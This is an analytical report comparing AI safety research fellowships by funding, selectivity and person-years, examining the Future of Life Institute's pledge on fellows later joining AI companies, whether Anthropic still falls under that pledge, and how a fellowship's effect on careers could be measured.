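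In 2025, Schmidt Sciences made 28 fellows eligible for more than $18 million in total, an average of about $640,000 each. The American Bazaar reported that the money would be paid over three years. The previous class of 25 was to get up to $12 million in total over two years, according to Schmidt Sciences (2024). Nineteen of them were early-career fellows, who could receive up to $300,000 each, according to a notice credited to Schmidt Futures. If everyone got the maximum, the six senior fellows would have received an average of about $1 million each.

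Only part of this money goes to safety. Among the 2026 fellows, Francis Bach at the French institute Inria plans to build an outside check on whether an AI system's actions are justified by evidence, and Sahar Abdelnabi in Tübingen is studying what happens when AI agents trust each other too much. But Schmidt Sciences also promotes fellows' work on drug discovery and energy storage. These projects are worthwhile but have little to do with preventing extinction, so AI2050 spends much less than its headline total on the problem FLI cares about.

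AI2050 and the PhD fellowships often fund people from the same circle at different career stages. Maksym Andriushchenko, an AI2050 early-career fellow in 2026, was in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class. Bernhard Schölkopf, an AI2050 senior fellow, co-supervised the PhD of the Buterin fellow Zhijing Jin. A donor who funds only established researchers won't produce more people like Andriushchenko in ten years.

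### Comparing the programs

The table uses the latest class with usable figures for each fellowship. The MATS amounts are based on summer 2027 rates, and AI2050's length and funding are from its 2025 class. The yearly amounts combine stipends with research and computing budgets. The Buterin amount includes the $10,000 fund on the assumption that it is yearly.

| Program | Fellows | Length | Money per fellow per year | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Person-years |
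|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin PhD, 2026 | 3 | 5 years | $50,000 plus tuition | – | – | up to 15 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | 4 | up to 5 years | $50,000 plus tuition | 397 | 1.0% | up to 20 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 10–12 weeks, often extended by 6–12 months | $187,000 plus housing, food and travel | 2,203 | 5.7% | about 73 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | – | 4 months | $380,000 | – | – | one third per fellow |
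| AI2050, 2026 | 28 | 3 years | $214,000 | – | – | up to 84 |

FLI doesn't give applicant numbers on its fellowship pages, so outsiders can't calculate how selective the Buterin fellowships are. Three awards would mean an acceptance rate of 0.8% if FLI drew as many applicants as Open Philanthropy did in 2021, or 3% if it drew 100. The smaller pool seems more plausible because FLI's subject is narrower and its rules exclude many existing students, but this is a guess.

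Even a real acceptance rate would need careful interpretation, because it depends on who applies. Most people can finish the first MATS form in an hour or two. Open Philanthropy applicants needed letters of recommendation, and new students applying to FLI must also apply to PhD programs, which discourages casual applications. Open Philanthropy's rate fell from 3.9% to 1.0% in three years, mainly because the number of applicants more than doubled, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the 2021 fellows were four times as good.

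Turning away many applicants also doesn't mean that a program is good at choosing. MATS (2026) compared applications to three recent classes with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the class. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors only rate people who were admitted, which makes any such link look weaker than it is. Still, if MATS has trouble predicting three months of research, FLI must find it harder to predict five years.

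Person-years measure scale more fairly than headcounts. The 120 MATS fellows worked about 28 person-years over 12 weeks, and if three quarters of them stay for another six months, that adds 45. This one summer class would then provide about three quarters as much research time as all 21 Buterin fellows, whose fellowships could fund at most 97 person-years in total. The AI2050 figure is the least comparable, because its fellows already have jobs and may spend the money on students or equipment.

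The value of a year also differs between programs. A PhD student may spend much of the first year on courses, whereas an Anthropic fellow starts with a mentor, a project and more computing money each month than a Buterin fellow gets in a year. Some PhD students can use computing funded by other grants, such as the $2.6 million over three years that Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley for Jacob Steinhardt's lab. At other universities, a budget of $10,000 a year could be too small for many experiments on large models.

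$250,000 would cover one Buterin PhD fellow for five years, excluding tuition, or the stipends and computing of five or six MATS fellows for 12 weeks, excluding housing and staff. MATS would show much sooner whether someone is good at AI safety research. The PhD makes more sense for someone who has already shown they are good at it and has a question that will take years to answer.

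## The pledge on later employment, and where fellows go

A Buterin PhD fellowship pays up to $250,000 over five years, not counting tuition. A fellow who then joins a leading AI company could owe more than that to charity within two years.

### What fellows agree to

Fellows confirm that they know the Future of Life Institute considers moving from a Buterin fellowship to certain AI companies "a net negative for humanity". They don't have to agree, but they promise to donate half their gross pay if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship.

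The pledge applies to companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence and are not "pushing for strong binding AI regulation". FLI gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Other companies that meet both conditions could presumably count too. The pledge also covers jobs on safety teams.

The donation is half of salary, bonuses and stock options. It goes each month to a charity that both FLI and the fellow accept.

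Suppose a fellow finishes in June 2028 and joins OpenAI in June 2029 for $300,000 a year. The fellow owes $12,500 a month, or $150,000 a year, before tax. If the whole donation is tax-deductible, the fellow pays tax on only $150,000. If none of it is, the fellow pays tax on the full $300,000 out of the remaining $150,000.

FLI gives no end date for the donations. They might stop in June 2030, when the two years are up, for a total of $150,000, or continue for as long as the fellow stays, for a total of $750,000 after five years. The second reading fits the wording better, because the two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job. A fellow who waited until July 2030 to join would owe nothing on either reading.

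The pledge has other gaps. A student who drops out of the fellowship to join Anthropic has arguably never "completed" it, although FLI surely wouldn't want to exempt that person. A summer internship at Google DeepMind during the PhD also comes before completion. FLI also doesn't explain whether a fellow who receives stock owes half when the company grants it, when it vests or when the fellow can sell it. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

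FLI's fellowship pages describe no way of enforcing the pledge, such as reporting, proof of donation or a penalty. FLI has normally paid out the whole award by the time a fellow owes anything, so it has nothing left to withhold. It might be able to sue, depending on what fellows sign, but it probably relies on their honesty and their concern for their reputations in a small field.

### When FLI added the pledge

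FLI doesn't say when it added the pledge, but it was most likely between late 2023 and August 2026. The current wording names xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, after applications for the first two classes had closed, so that wording can't have been in those calls. The conditions that circulated with the call for the 2024 class included a supportive adviser and attendance at annual workshops, but no pledge. The pledge was on FLI's website by August 2026.

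The pledge probably doesn't bind the earlier classes. Fellows make the promise "if I accept a Buterin Fellowship", and 12 of the 21 accepted theirs before this wording could have existed. FLI could have asked them to sign later, but there is no sign that it did. That leaves at most nine people bound by it, or five if the 2024 class didn't sign either.

None of those nine was due to finish before 2027, when the 2024 postdocs' three-year terms end. Unless someone left early, the pledge hasn't yet kept anyone from taking a job, and there is no track record to judge it by.

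The pledge also doesn't appear on the Future of Life Institute's page for its US-China governance fellowship. This is odd, because a governance fellow could later join an AI company's policy team and lobby on the regulation FLI cares about. If money from AI companies distorts judgment, it seems at least as likely to do so there as in a technical safety job.

### FLI's case for the pledge

FLI's stated reason is that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". It doesn't explain on its fellowship pages how it gets from that aim to "net negative for humanity", so readers have to infer some of the steps.

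The argument starts from the idea that people judge a company's risks less honestly when their income depends on it. FLI follows the same principle itself and refuses donations from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI, according to its Future of Life Institute finances page. Some people inside the industry also think the money matters. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, told Axios that there was nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because none of the stock had vested. (Coxon still held stock in OpenAI, a previous employer.)

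FLI also believes the companies aren't ready for what they are building. Fortune (2025) reported that all eight companies in FLI's December 2025 safety index got Ds and Fs for existential safety. FLI runs the index, but a panel of AI academics and governance experts did the grading.

The more surprising claim is that safety staff contribute to the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lends it support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If so, good safety work helps Anthropic hire, and better hiring helps it compete. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

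But none of this shows that the harm outweighs the good. One safety researcher does little to speed up a company of thousands, and may also do little to reduce the danger. Whether the job does more good than harm depends on which effect is larger, and FLI's fellowship pages include no estimate of either.

### The case for working inside a company

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which safety methods can spread once a company publishes them, and competitors copy responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Anthropic has also argued, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

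Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, doesn't think this is a good trade. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its "top" is still far from adequate. If so, other companies copy Anthropic's speed along with safety practices that aren't good enough.

Insiders can also apply political pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The same letter from 1,200 academics would have been easier to dismiss. But senior executives, including Amodei, also signed, so the letter is weak evidence that safety staff can push a company further than its leaders want to go.

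If a Buterin fellow turns down a safety position at OpenAI because of the pledge, OpenAI will usually hire someone else, possibly someone who worries less about extinction. The pledge then improves matters only if the fellow does enough good elsewhere to outweigh any good lost by having the replacement at OpenAI.

The pledge could also deter strong applicants. Someone with a 30% chance of taking a company job paying $300,000 a year soon after the PhD and staying three years would give away $135,000 on average. That is a large sum compared with the award's value, particularly for a student whose university would have paid a stipend anyway. The best students tend to have the most other funding, so they lose the least by declining.

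FLI might be happy to lose applicants who plan to work at OpenAI. The deterrent is also weaker than it looks, because a fellow can spend two years at a university or nonprofit and then join a company without owing anything. Even a fellow who pays would keep $150,000 of a $300,000 salary before tax, nearly twice a Buterin postdoc's stipend. FLI chooses its class sizes, so only the number and quality of applications would show whether good people have stopped applying.

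The worry about conflicts of interest is well founded and is a good reason to want some safety researchers outside the companies. But the pledge depends on the claim that joining a company's safety team does net harm, which is much less certain. A donor who shares the worry but doesn't accept that claim could offer a fellowship without the pledge and lose little.

### Whether Anthropic still meets the conditions

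FLI's list of companies has a problem. Anthropic is on it, but Anthropic now asks for binding regulation.

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The second essay, on November 30, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

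The legislation FLI has itself called for is the best guide to what it means by "strong". On September 16, 2026, it signed a letter to Senate leaders that sets out minimum requirements for a federal law, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). On December 4, it published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The table compares the two with Amodei's position.

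| Issue | FLI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Binding, set by government | Required by law |
| Outside checks | Mandatory independent audits and testing before use | Testing, auditing and embedded evaluators |
| State laws | States can go further than federal law | States can go further in most areas |
| Most dangerous systems | Outright ban | Government power to block them, but no general pause |

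They overlap a great deal, but differ most clearly on whether to pause AI development. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some people who welcomed Amodei's essay still found it too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

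FLI could reply that an essay isn't the same as pushing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. If statements were enough, OpenAI and xAI might also have a claim to come off the list. The proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, so turning them into law will take a lot of lobbying.

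FLI was publicly critical of Anthropic that fall. In October 2026 its fellowship page still listed Anthropic among the companies that race and don't push for strong regulation. The September letter said the leading companies, with no exception for Anthropic, "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Both came before Amodei's second essay.

On the plain meaning of the words, Anthropic at the end of 2026 is pushing for binding regulation, and mandatory audits and speed limits are hard to call weak. It still seems to be racing, but the pledge covers only companies that meet both conditions. A fellow who joined Anthropic now could reasonably argue that the pledge doesn't apply, and FLI could reply that the fellow had signed a pledge that names Anthropic. FLI could fix this by reviewing the list every year. That would also give companies a small reason to support regulation,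 which may be why FLI added the regulation condition.

### Where the fellows are now

FLI lists a current job for only one of its 21 Buterin fellows, Zhijing Jin at Toronto. For 19 of the others it lists a university, generally the one where they held the fellowship.

| University | PhD fellows | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 6 | 1 |
| Oxford | 3 | 1 |
| Stanford | 2 | 0 |
| MIT | 1 | 1 |
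| Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Washington | 1 each | 0 |

The remaining fellow, the postdoc Ekdeep Singh Lubana, has no affiliation on the list. The list includes no company, nonprofit or government body other than the universities. Some fellows may still have joined one, since several members of the 2022 class have probably finished by now and FLI doesn't update the entries consistently. FLI writes that fellows have gone on to join "leading institutions" but doesn't name the institutions or say how many fellows joined them.

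Open Philanthropy's fellowship is older, and some of its fellows have well-known careers. Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Ethan Perez joined Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Adam Gleave co-founded another, FAR.AI. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and FAR.AI signed the same September letter as FLI. These four fellows are prominent and may not be typical of all 40.

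Among the shorter programs, Anthropic's headline figure of 80% is the share of fellows who produced papers, and MATS's 75% is the share who stay on for an extension, so neither measures later employment. Even job figures would be hard to compare, because the funders disagree about what a good outcome is. The Anthropic Fellows Program counts a graduate who joins Anthropic's safety team as a success, while FLI considers such a hire a net loss for humanity.

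### Why job counts don't measure a fellowship's effect

Suppose 15 of the 21 Buterin fellows are working on AI safety in 2032. The fellowships' effect would be 15 minus the number who would have been doing so without them. If 13 would have done it anyway, FLI spent about $5 million, not counting tuition, to gain two researchers, or $2.5 million each. If only five would have, the same 15 jobs would include a gain of ten researchers, at $500,000 each.

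The number who would have done it anyway could easily be high. FLI picks people who already want to work on AI safety and have convinced reviewers they'd be good at it. Open Philanthropy also supported most of the first PhD class. Luck matters too, because there are so few fellows that one person changing jobs moves the share by almost five percentage points.

The pledge makes counts of where fellows go harder to interpret. People who plan to work at OpenAI may not apply, so a low share of fellows at AI companies could reflect who accepted the award rather than a change of mind. Others may wait until the two years are over, so a count after 18 months would miss them.

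Papers have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute lists a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) that three fellows from the first class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, wrote with others. The fellowship might have brought them together, or they might have worked together anyway. The institute's page for postdocs still has "No results to show yet" four years after the first postdoc was chosen, but that could mean nobody has filled it in.

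A better test would compare the fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed out, whom FLI should be able to identify from its shortlists. It could look up what both groups were doing five years later and ask the runners-up how they paid for their PhDs. If most of the runners-up had found other money and were doing the same kind of research, the fellowships would have changed little. The groups would be small, and because FLI presumably chose the stronger candidates, the comparison would probably overstate the fellowships' effect somewhat. It would still be much more informative than a list of the fellows' jobs, and FLI could do it cheaply during the pause.
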